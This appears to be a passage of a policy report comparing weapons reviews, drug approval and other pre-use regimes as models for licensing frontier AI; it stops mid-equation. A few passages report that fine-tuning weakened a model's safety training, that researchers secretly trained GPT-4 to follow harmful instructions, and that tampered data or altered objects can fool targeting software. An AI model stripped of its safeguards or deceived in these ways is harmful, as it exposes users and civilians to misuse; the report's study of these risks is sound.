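# Pre-deployment legal review regimes as models for frontier AI approval

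## What a legal review before use decides

A pre-use review is a judgement, with legal effect, made about a product before anyone uses, sells, fields or exports it. Several bodies of law require one. States examine new weapons, medicines agencies approve drugs, aviation authorities certify aircraft designs, and export authorities classify sensitive technology. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some heads of AI companies have called for something similar for the most capable AI models. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed licensing proposal, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the idea's public supporters at the time.

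Every pre-deployment reviewer has to judge uses that haven't happened yet. A weapons lawyer has a design and some test results, but the weapon has not yet been used in battle. A medicines agency has data on a few thousand trial patients for a drug that millions of people may take. Reviewers usually cope by assuming how people will use the product and judging it on that basis. For a drug, the assumed use comes from the label, but an AI model that can write software, draft a contract and advise on a rash has no comparable label.

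### Review before use and remedies after harm

A legal system can also wait. It can let the product out and deal with any harm through liability, recall or prosecution.

Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, uses a small model to make a serious economic case for waiting until harm occurs. A firm spends x on care, and an accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The best level of care for society minimizes the total, x + p(x)h. A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes faces that same total, so it chooses the right amount of care without a regulator reviewing its product first.

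That result holds only if the firm can pay. Suppose the harm would be $1 billion and the firm owns $50 million. Cutting the probability of an accident by one percentage point saves the public $10 million in expected harm but saves the firm only $500,000, so the firm will skip precautions that are well worth taking. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem and names safety regulation as one response to it. Suits also fail when nobody can trace the harm. If a firm pays only with probability q, courts would have to multiply damages by 1/q to restore the incentive, but the firm still can't pay more than it owns.

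In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) based the choice between liability and regulation on four considerations: whether the authority or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the full harm, whether it would be sued at all, and what each system costs to run. Developers of frontier AI know far more about their models than any ministry does, which favours liability. Cost also favours liability, up to a point, because courts get involved only when harm occurs, while a reviewer has to examine harmless products too. The other two considerations favour regulation, because the harm from a large cyberattack could exceed what even a big company owns, and tracing it to a particular model is hard. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) found surprisingly few verifiable cases of concrete harm from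 modified models, and suggested that the difficulty of proving causation was one possible reason.

Recall has a different weakness, which is that it comes late. *Certified Safe* recounts that in 1937 the American firm S.E. Massengill shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who recovered the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people had died. Prosecution also comes late, and it punishes a person for a past act without deciding whether the product should stay on sale.

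### A veto, and duties that stop short of one

Reviews before use differ a good deal in force, and the strongest kind is approval regulation. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines this as a regime in which a regulator both requires a firm to test its product before taking some further step, such as releasing it, and uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step.

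Many AI rules do not require approval before release. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, but gave it no power to stop a release because of bad results. The European Union's AI Act calls for checks against standards before certain high-risk systems go into use. Carpenter and Ezell treat this as a control on market entry, a category that includes many kinds of control besides approval. A duty to publish a safety framework is weaker still, since a firm can publish a poor one and release the model anyway.

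This combination leads the firm to run more tests than it otherwise would, and to run them the way the regulator wants, because a regulator usually sets a higher bar for release than the firm would set for itself. A drug company also wants a good reputation with the agency because the agency will rule on the other molecules it has in development. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the experiments account for most of the cost of such a regime, and the agency's own decision for only a small part. A proposal for an "FDA for AI" therefore involves a large testing programme, even if it doesn't mention one.

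A government could also hold a veto before a model is trained. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a path in which companies first notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before they start, which is the only step that amounts to a veto. *Certified Safe* would require authorisation before training from the outset, partly because someone could steal a trained model before its developer releases it.

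### What the four older regimes ask

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances" (quoted in Buchan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*). Each state reviews its own weapons, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reads the article as requiring states to set up an internal procedure for this review.

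The U.S. Code's section on *New drugs* forbids bringing a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect. The applicant must show that the drug is safe and, since *Public Law 87-781* (1962), that it works under the conditions of use on its label.

The US Federal Aviation Administration uses ground and flight tests of prototypes to decide whether an aircraft design meets its safety rules. Its type certificate approves the design. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that a separate production certificate approves the manufacture of copies.

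Classifying an item for export means comparing its technical features with a control list, a published list of goods, software and technology whose export may need a licence. The result determines only whether the exporter needs a licence for a given destination, user or use.

Only some of these regimes assess whether a product is safe. Weapons reviewers determine whether a weapon is lawful, and a lawful weapon can still cause terrible harm. Drug and aircraft regulators make findings about safety, which by statute are the basis for permission to sell or fly. Export classification involves no finding on lawfulness or safety, and a harmless machine tool may need a licence for export to one country but not to another.

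The difference also applies to AI. A model that writes excellent software might be lawful to use and safe for its customers, but a government might still not want a rival's armed forces to have it, so one verdict would not settle all three questions.

### What the reviewer of an AI model has in front of them

A general-purpose AI model has no single stated use and can do many kinds of tasks, such as translating a letter, finding a bug in a program and explaining a tax rule. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

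Developers train such a model on enormous amounts of text, images or other data rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Each time the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, calls these strengths the model's weights. They are a very large set of numbers that can be stored as a computer file. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model without having paid for the training.

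A company can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through an app or a programming interface, which allows it to watch for misuse, block some requests, change the model or switch it off. Or it can publish the weights for download. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines, and the company can neither see what they do with it nor make them install a corrected version. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but private copies remain, and inspectors can't collect them as they collected gallons of Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937.

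Whichever way a company releases a model, other people go on changing what it does:

- Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller set of data, and it changes the weights themselves.
- Added tools leave the weights alone but let the model act, for example by searching the web, running programs or sending orders to another computer.
- New instructions change how the model responds to everything after them. A customer can rewrite them in a minute.

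These changes can be large and cheap. Williams and colleagues report a 2023 survey by Davidson and others of ways to improve a model after its main training. Most of the methods raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Changes can also make a model less safe, sometimes unintentionally. Williams and colleagues describe one experiment in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety training. In another, researchers secretly trained OpenAI's GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions even though OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers, so keeping the weights private gives a reviewer less assurance than one might expect.

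### Five questions, and a model that ends up in a hospital

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model, sells it mainly as a tool for writing software, and publishes the weights. A firm that supplies hospitals downloads the weights and fine-tunes the model on clinical notes. It then connects the model to patient records and the prescribing system, and instructs it to summarise each case and suggest a dose. Williams and colleagues list Meditron, a medical model built on Meta's Llama, as a real example of this kind of adaptation.

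Five questions serve to compare the regimes with one another and with any review of a model like this one:

1. What is the unit of review?
2. Which uses does the reviewer assume?
3. What evidence must the reviewer have, and at what threshold does it suffice?
4. Who decides?
5. What change or new fact reopens the decision?

**Unit of review.** A medicines agency rules on a molecule and an aviation authority on a design. In the hospital case, the unit might be the original weights, the fine-tuned weights, or the finished system with its instructions and access to records. The hospital would learn little about doses from a verdict on the original weights. But reviewing every finished system would mean an enormous caseload. By early 2025 the hosting site Hugging Face reportedly held over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Carpenter and Ezell also note that regulators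 can pool the experience of thousands of patients because all of them took the same molecule. Reports about a model's many variants can't be pooled in the same way, since an error in the hospital version may or may not occur in the others.

**Assumed uses.** Weapons law deliberately limits the uses a reviewer must consider. According to the ICRC commentary quoted in the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, a state must judge a weapon's "normal or expected use" but need not foresee every misuse, since people can use almost any weapon unlawfully. Under that rule, a reviewer of the coding model would examine faulty code, and perhaps help with hacking, but not prescriptions. If the reviewer had to consider every possible use, testing would never end. Yet some kind of medical use was entirely predictable, even though this supplier's fine-tuning data and this hospital's prescribing system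 were not. Williams and colleagues think it unlikely that original developers could predict or address the risks of every later modification.

**Evidence and threshold.** The 1962 drug law requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical ones, that bear on the use described on the label. Aviation has a numerical standard for failure of one in a billion. No major jurisdiction had publicly settled on an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI as of April 2026, according to *Bounding the Black Box*, a proposal for statistical certification. Even if one had, the coding company could not have shown that it met the rate for doses, because it had no patients, no prescribing system and no reason to run a trial. The supplier could run a trial, but it is badly placed to test whether the underlying model helps people break into computer networks, which could do far more harm.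 The two kinds of evidence therefore have to come from different firms at different times.

The state that wants a weapon decides whether it passes review, while an agency independent of the seller decides for drugs. For AI models, the developer has mostly decided. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes protocols for approving or rejecting an AI system's release, and notes that uncertainty about later effects and the variety of release methods make these decisions hard. In the hospital case, the company that trained the model has never seen the ward, and the supplier, which knows the ward, has only partial knowledge of the training. A health regulator might have power over the supplier's product but none over the company that made the weights. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring firms that deploy a model, as well as its developers, to obtain approval,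 though they doubt that the deploying firms have the expertise or access to test as thoroughly.

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 (*P.L. 75–717*), as amended, allows a drug's approval to be reopened when new clinical experience or tests by new methods show that the drug no longer counts as safe for its approved conditions of use. Here only the knowledge about the drug has changed, whereas an AI model may itself change after approval. A rule for reopening a model's approval therefore has to specify how much change, in the model or in what is known about it, is enough.

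*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) shows how easily such a rule can miss models it was meant to cover. Suppose the law covers any model whose training takes more than 100 units of computation, and a developer uses 30 units to fine-tune a model that took 80 to train. The result has had 110 units of training, but neither run crossed the threshold, so a law that counted each run separately would not cover it. A rule can also require too much review. If every change reopened the review, the hospital supplier would need permission to correct a sentence in its instructions, but if no change did, the approval would soon describe a product that nobody was using. If the coding company had kept the weights on its servers, an authority that changed its mind could order it to withdraw the model. Because the company published them, the authority can stop the supplier's sales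 and forbid further distribution, but copies already on other people's machines will keep working.

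## Weapons reviews under Article 36

Weapons review has the longest history of the four regimes. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, a group of states gave up exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grammes and agreed to confer again when science produced new arms. A century later, during the drafting of Additional Protocol I, some states proposed an international body to judge new weapons. The proposal found little support, according to Goussac and Liivoja's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), and Article 36 leaves each state to judge its own weapons.

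### What triggers a review, and who is bound

A state must review a new weapon, means or method of warfare whenever it studies, develops, buys or adopts one. A means is equipment, and a method is a way of using it, such as bombing from high altitude. Buchan thinks a light review is enough while a state is only studying a weapon, but that scrutiny should increase once development begins.

Under Article 36, a weapon is "new" if it is new to the state concerned. A state that buys a weapon off the shelf must review it even if other armies have used it for years, according to the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, 2006). The buyer can't rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another government. A weapon also needs a fresh review if a modification alters its function, or if the state joins a treaty that may affect the weapon. Private developers have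 no obligations under Article 36. In Buchan's reading, the state's duty arises when it examines a developer's product, perhaps because it wants to buy the product or because the developer has applied for an export licence. Software written for the police needs a review once a state sees a military use for it.

Under the phrase "in some or all circumstances", a state can't field a weapon if every use would break the law, but it can field the weapon with restrictions if only some uses would. Buchan's example is an autonomous incendiary weapon, which a reviewer could approve for use against structures and empty vehicles but not against people. The reviewer applies every rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law, so two states that have signed different treaties can reach different conclusions about the same weapon.

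Additional Protocol I had 174 parties in about 2021, according to Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review*. Another 22 states were outside it, including the United States, Israel, India, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey. The United States has nevertheless run formal weapons reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. Israel also reviews its weapons and praises the practice, but does not accept that it is obliged to conduct reviews.

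Lawyers disagree about whether these states are bound anyway by customary law, which grows out of what states generally do in the belief that they must. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (Cambridge University Press, published online 2017) treats Article 36 as restating the older duty to carry out one's legal obligations in good faith. Buchan adds two points in favour of custom, the treaty's very large number of parties and the forerunner of 1868. The claim still looks weak on this evidence. Most parties don't seem to carry out reviews, and the United States, the best-known non-party that reviews its weapons, has said expressly that Article 36 does not reflect custom. Its position matters because, when nearly every state has joined a treaty, the few outside it provide the best evidence of what states would do without it.

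A narrower duty has firmer support in Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to respect the law of war and ensure respect for it. Buchan infers that a state must check a weapon against the law of war before fielding it, though he doesn't think the article requires review at the research stage or against other branches of law. In *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (July 2026), Goussac and Liivoja point out that the article's general wording isn't limited to new weapons or to the period before use, so it suits software that changes after an army has fielded it.

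### From a description to a list of conditions

Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle that carries a machine gun and picks its own targets by pre-programmed criteria. The reviewer starts with a description of the vehicle, its intended targets and the damage it does. How the army plans to use the vehicle matters as much as the hardware, since a weapon may pass review for one use and fail for another. Reviewers therefore read doctrine, tactics and rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force) as well as the technical file.

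Reviewers judge a weapon on its normal or expected use, not on every possible misuse, as the ICRC's commentary allows. The commentary also distinguishes an unlawful weapon from an unlawful use. Poison is unlawful in itself, whereas a precise weapon remains lawful even if soldiers unlawfully attack civilians with it. Other rules govern that attack, and Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to have legal advisers available to commanders.

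The rule is workable partly because the reviewer and the user belong to the same state. An army writes its own doctrine, so it can predict how it will use the vehicle better than a medicines agency can predict how doctors will use a drug once its label is approved. The army also cannot narrow the review by describing the vehicle as harmless, because any use its manuals plan for is an expected use.

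Next come the rules against particular weapons. Among other things they ban biological and chemical weapons, bullets that expand in the body, and weapons that injure mainly with fragments X-rays can't detect. None of these rules touches the vehicle, so the reviewer turns to the rules that apply to every weapon:

- **Unnecessary suffering.** A weapon must not injure soldiers beyond what its military purpose can justify. Many states treat this as a balance between the expected injury and the military advantage, and ordinary machine-gun bullets pass.
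- **Indiscriminate effects.** Troops must be able to aim the weapon at a specific military target and limit its effects. For the vehicle, the answer depends on how well it tells soldiers from civilians.

The US Defense Department's manual covers the same issues in three questions, as McKee and Colclough explain in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. Reviewers check whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it falls into a prohibited category.

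Lawand would also have reviewers check a weapon against the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience", phrases from a provision known as the Martens clause. Buchan treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules, not as a separate test. The disagreement matters for weapons that select their own human targets, because no treaty specifically bans them. A reviewer who follows Lawand may be able to refuse such a weapon under the clause alone, which a reviewer who follows Buchan could not do.

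Suppose tests show that the vehicle distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. Buchan's reviewer would approve it with a checklist that limits it to the conditions in which it is accurate. Lawand would put such limits into the rules of engagement or operating procedures, and notes that a reviewer can also demand design changes before approval. She finds it hard to justify buying a weapon without a favourable finding. US Navy rules forbid acquiring or fielding a weapon without a legal review.

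Lawand wants mostly technical and medical evidence. On accuracy, this includes failure rates, the area the weapon covers and the danger from unexploded munitions. On injuries, it includes the size of the wound, the likely death rates in the field and in hospital, and whether a reasonably equipped medical facility could treat the victims. A US Army regulation lets the Army's chief lawyer call for experiments, including tests of how projectiles wound.

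Lawand's guide sets no pass mark for any of this. A reviewer can learn how often the vehicle mistakes a civilian for a soldier, but the guide gives no maximum acceptable error rate. A lawyer has to judge that from technical data, and the lawyer usually works for the defence ministry that wants the weapon. Sweden is an exception because the government as a whole appoints the reviewing body.

### Blinding lasers in the 1990s

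Before the Protocol's negotiators met, government experts had listed light flashes and laser beams among the future weapons that worried them. By the early 1990s, lasers that could permanently blind soldiers were a practical possibility, but a reviewer would have found no rule specifically banning them.

That left the general rules against indiscriminate effects and unnecessary suffering. A laser beam goes where someone points it, so the charge of indiscriminate effects was weak, and the case depended on unnecessary suffering. Lawand later suggested that reviewers ask whether a weapon causes a disability specific to its design, whether the harm is permanent, and whether doctors could treat it under field conditions. All three answers count against a weapon built to burn the retina. But reviewers also had to consider the military advantage, and defenders of the weapon could argue that a blinded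 soldier was better off than a dead one. In 1988 the US Army's Judge Advocate General had concluded that using lasers against soldiers would be lawful.

States settled the question by treaty on 13 October 1995, when they adopted a protocol on blinding laser weapons, the fourth attached to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The protocol bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, meaning eyes without magnifying optics, even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. A reviewer in a state bound by the protocol could now refuse such a weapon without weighing suffering against advantage. The reviewer would still need to study the design, because the ban doesn't cover a laser rangefinder that might injure someone's eyes by accident but isn't designed to blind.

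The same laser could have passed review in 1994 and failed in 1996 because the law had changed. Britain and Norway reduce this risk by telling reviewers to consider how the law is likely to develop, which may keep them from buying a weapon shortly before it is banned. National reviews had not produced a common answer on whether deliberate blinding was lawful.

### Few states review, and fewer publish

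In 2006 the ICRC knew of nine states with a review mechanism. Jevglevskaja later found at least twenty. Thirteen of them had confirmed their reviews to the ICRC or in interviews with her. The other seven, including Russia, Italy and Mexico, had made official statements, some of which were little more than claims to comply with Article 36. Excluding the United States and Israel, which are not parties, leaves 18 of the 174 parties, or about one in ten. Some of the rest may rely on other states' reviews, although Lawand says a state buying a weapon is not allowed to do this. India has expressed doubts about weapons reviews in general, and China and Brazil have questioned their usefulness for autonomous weapons.

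By 2006, six states had given the ICRC the documents that set up their review procedures. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) later described the procedures of nine countries, based on questionnaires sent to their authorities. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a meeting in Geneva that March at which government experts compared national practices. Parties to the Protocol must share their procedures with one another but need not share their findings. Buchan reports that states tend to conduct reviews in secret and often classify the results. American practice is more open. Lawand cites a US official's account that most of the country's review reports are unclassified and available on request. Outsiders can therefore learn something about how states review weapons, but they can seldom check how often a reviewer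 has refused one.

### Which military AI needs a review

Decision-support software, which advises people but doesn't fire anything, is harder to classify than an autonomous gun, which is plainly a weapon. Buchan relies on a common definition of a means of warfare as equipment that isn't itself a weapon but directly affects a force's capacity to attack. The definition doesn't cover software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. Buchan concludes that it does cover two Israeli systems: Lavender, which marks people as suspected members of armed groups, and Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Human officers make the final decision in both cases, but Buchan considers it enough that the software informs the choice of targets.

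The United States reviews a narrower range of technology. It reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and the Army's definition of a system includes only components with a direct injuring or damaging effect. Under that definition, a program that proposes targets could be exempt from weapons review. The program would still have to comply with the law of war under a separate Defense Department directive, cited by McKee and Colclough, that covers the department's information systems.

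A general-purpose language model is even harder to classify. The same model might summarise maintenance records and rank targets, and only the second use makes it a means of warfare under Buchan's test, so reviewing the model without considering its uses would settle little. Goussac and Liivoja favour a functional approach, in which the reviewer asks whether international law regulates each of the software's functions. This takes longer than deciding whether the whole product is a "means", but it avoids a dispute over labels that could leave an important use unexamined.

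Cyber weapons raised many of these problems first, and *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (Vestner and Borgesano, Lieber Institute, 2025) draws lessons from them for AI. States review cyber tools that can cause harm or destruction, but not tools meant for use below the threshold of armed conflict. States should review software that began as a civilian product when they acquire it for use in conflict. The same approach would bring a commercial AI model within Article 36 when an army adopts it for targeting, even if its developer never intended it for war.

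### When an update makes a system new

Operators often tailor a cyber tool to one target and then keep modifying it. Vestner and Borgesano take their test for a new review from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. The test requires another review after significant changes, but not after minor ones that leave the operational effects unchanged. Buchan holds much the same view. He would require a review if software that defends an army's own networks gained the ability to pursue attackers into their networks, but not if a drone were made lighter to save fuel. He rejects continuous review throughout a system's life, although Australia plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons in roughly that way.

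Retraining makes this test harder to apply. McKee and Colclough describe a scenario from a 2025 symposium in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the other side's targeting software stops recognising them. Engineers might have a fix within hours. Under US Army policy, a change that substantially alters a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the earlier legal opinion, and a central office must write a new one. It isn't clear whether retraining the software to recognise tanks covered in tyres counts as such a change. The intended use is the same, but the errors may differ. For example, the software might start misidentifying objects in scrapyards as tanks. Only new tests could show whether that has happened, so it would make sense to require them after every retraining, even where the change turns out to be too small for a new legal opinion.

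McKee and Colclough propose moving some of the review work closer to the fighting. Lawyers attached to units could write preliminary reviews, or headquarters could approve a base system and let regional commands review its modifications. Vestner and Borgesano also see a useful model in Germany, which reviews cyber tools alongside the planning of operations. Buchan is more doubtful about reviews in the field, because a commander's lawyer may lack the technical knowledge to judge a complex AI system and may have nobody to ask. Approving a base system centrally and giving local lawyers narrow powers over updates would meet part of his objection, provided someone on site can run the tests.

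### Whether anyone can foresee the effects

A reviewer can judge a weapon by its expected use only if its effects in that use are reasonably predictable. Engineers can measure a shell's accuracy on a range and explain from its design why the results should hold elsewhere, but developers often can't explain why a neural network gives the answers it does. Buchan warns that a good record of telling soldiers from civilians may then be due more to luck than judgement. Goussac and Liivoja add that such systems can fail when conditions differ from those in the training data, and that tampering with the data may introduce errors that normal tests don't reveal. An enemy can also exploit the system in the field, and Buchan gives the example of someone altering a school bus's appearance until the software classifies it as a military transport vehicle.

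Good test results are still useful because they show the reviewer how the system behaved under the conditions tested. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that simulations and field trials can give only a partial picture, and that data from one conflict may be a poor guide to another. The organisation also finds that armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it. The reviewer therefore has reasonable evidence about familiar settings but weak evidence about the unfamiliar ones where battles often take place.

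Systems that keep learning after an army fields them are harder to review, because the tests describe an earlier version. An army could insist on a version with fixed weights. But Goussac and Liivoja observe that suppliers increasingly deliver military AI as a service and update it as they go, so a buyer may have to negotiate for a fixed version. The supplier may also hold most of the performance data and be unwilling to share its trade secrets. The state still has a legal duty to review the weapon, even when it can't get the information it needs to do so.

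Buchan would require technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, he would have the reviewer impose strict limits, such as confining the system to defensive use, stable surroundings or operation under direct human control. If those limits aren't enough, the system may fail the review. This is a demanding standard for software built on neural networks, and most such systems that passed would probably do so because of the limits.

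### Reviews as advice to commanders

Some legal rules depend on facts that a reviewer can't have. An attack is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and the commander on the spot knows most about both. But the commander has not seen the test results. Buchan therefore describes a review as a "dyadic process" in which the reviewer explains where the system makes it harder to obey the law and the commander applies that advice to the facts.

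Buchan illustrates this with Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks people to their homes so that forces can strike them there. These strikes put families and neighbours at risk, and some of the people tracked may have little military importance. He thinks reviewers should warn commanders of both problems and require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack. He also wants them to tell commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are nearby or using a less destructive weapon.

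Most of the advice in Buchan's examples goes from the reviewer to the commander. For the exchange to run both ways, commanders would have to report failures to the reviewer. Lawand's guide already calls for a new review when new evidence about performance appears. Commanders also need time to use the advice. In 2025, British forces in Estonia tried out a digital targeting system that its promoters said could cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that an army can't use time pressure it created itself as an excuse for skipping precautions. It also fears that operators will defer to the software, and wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have safeguards.

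The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how much the lawfulness of a strike can depend on the data used at the time. Human Rights Watch cites reports that American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, combined with Anthropic's Claude, to identify priority targets and help select munitions. Senior officials credited AI-enabled targeting with much of the campaign's speed and scale, while some critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault,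 as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that a human makes the final decision, and reports that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. If outdated intelligence was the cause, a reviewer could not have discovered it by testing the software months earlier, but could have made it a condition of use that operators check the age of their information about a building before proposing it as a target.

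Goussac and Liivoja conclude that legal reviews of military AI are essential but insufficient. Reviews are essential because the law requires them and because no international inspectors check military AI as they do nuclear and chemical weapons. A state that explains how it reviews its systems gives other states at least some reason for confidence. Reviews are insufficient partly because of technical problems, which better testing and earlier access to suppliers' data could reduce. But even with perfect tests, a reviewer can only apply existing law, and can't decide for all states how much human involvement an attack should require or which uses of AI should be off limits. States would have to negotiate those rules, as they did for blinding lasers. Goussac and Liivoja expect reviewers' practical experience to inform such negotiations, but other states can learn from it only if governments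 publish more than most do now.

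## Drug approval

States review their own weapons, but a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must satisfy an outside agency under a standard of proof set by Congress. Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, the government could inspect drugs and remove bad ones from the market but, as Carpenter and Ezell recount, could not block their sale in advance. Congress added a safety review in 1938, after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States.

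### What the company must prove

The 1962 law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies, quotes the statutory definition. The law requires well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts can conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug will have the effect the company claims under the conditions of use on its label.

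The law requires controls because patients can seem to improve for reasons other than the drug. Some recover on their own, some feel better because someone is treating them, and some look better to a doctor who hopes the drug works. A controlled trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who take a placebo or an existing treatment. In the strongest designs, patients are assigned to a treatment at random, and neither they nor their doctors know which one they received. The company also states in advance what it will measure and how it will analyse the data. The effect must be large enough to matter to patients, since a very large trial can detect even a trivial benefit.

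To approve a drug, the FDA must find it both effective and safe for its intended use. Because every drug has side effects, "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks. Side effects that are tolerable in a drug for advanced cancer would keep a headache pill from being approved. Both findings apply to a particular use, so a drug that passes for one disease may fail for another.

### From the laboratory to the label

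A company first tests the drug in the laboratory and in animals to learn how the body absorbs and clears it and which organs it damages at high doses. Researchers use the results to choose a first human dose that is probably harmless. The company then files an Investigational New Drug application with the FDA, which describes those results, the manufacturing process and the planned trial. The trial may begin 30 days later unless the FDA puts it on hold. An ethics board must also approve the trial, and the participants must give informed consent.

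Trials on people usually run in three phases, whose typical sizes appear in FDA regulations:

- **Phase I** involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers. Researchers raise the dose gradually and watch for toxic effects.
- **Phase II** involves up to several hundred patients and gives the first evidence on whether the drug works, and at what dose.
- **Phase III** involves several hundred to several thousand patients and supplies most of the evidence for approval.

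Drug trials put more people at risk only as the evidence grows. By the end of Phase II at the latest, before the most expensive trials begin, the FDA also wants to discuss how a company plans to prove that its drug is effective. This lets the agency influence what evidence the company produces, as well as judge it.

After Phase III the company submits a New Drug Application containing the trial data, manufacturing details and a proposed label. FDA reviewers often reanalyse the individual patient data themselves. In a standard review they aim to decide within ten months of accepting the application. The approved label states the disease, the dose and the known risks, and the company's advertising must be consistent with it. After approval the company must report side effects, admit inspectors to its factories and, often, run further studies. The FDA can order changes to the label or withdraw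 the approval.

### One pivotal trial or two

A pivotal trial is one a company designs to support approval. For decades the FDA normally asked for two. A 1997 law allowed it to accept one together with confirmatory evidence, such as data from a related disease or a clear account of the drug's mechanism. In February 2026 two senior FDA officials, Prasad and Makary, made this the default for new products in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. They still reserve the right to ask for a second trial, for example when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the trial measured only a short-term outcome.

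The case for two trials is statistical. By the usual convention, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in a single trial, or 250 in 10,000. Its chance of appearing to work in two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary accept this arithmetic but argue that companies no longer test inert substances at random, since laboratory work gives them good reasons to expect an effect.

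That answers the worry better when more of the drugs entering trials work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and a trial passes 90% of the drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't. If each drug gets one trial, there are 90 true successes and about 22 false ones, so about a fifth of the drugs that pass don't work. A second trial reduces the false successes to fewer than one. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs work, a single trial gives 450 true successes and about 12 false ones, an error rate below 3%. One trial is therefore a reasonable default for a drug with a well-understood mechanism, but it is risky for a drug that is unlikely to work. The FDA allows for this in its draft by saying that the usual 2.5% threshold may be too lax when the prior evidence is weak.

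In its June 2026 draft, the FDA asks for either a highly persuasive single trial or a source of strong confirmatory evidence, with some flexibility for severe or rare diseases. Comments were due by 22 September, according to Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). When a company runs two trials, the FDA notes that two different designs can be more persuasive than an exact repeat, which may reproduce a hidden flaw.

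The FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs is a smaller change than it sounds, since more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had only one pivotal trial, as BioPharma Dive reported. A single trial may also prove effectiveness but be too small or too short to establish safety, so the company may still need a larger or longer one. Former FDA officials objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*).

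### What a clean safety record can show

The FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) sets out how many people should typically have taken a drug before approval if it is intended for long-term treatment of non-life-threatening conditions. The total is about 1,500, including 300 to 600 people treated for six months and 100 for a year. These numbers limit what anyone can conclude when a particular harm never appears.

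Suppose each patient independently has a probability p of suffering the harm. The chance that none of n patients suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

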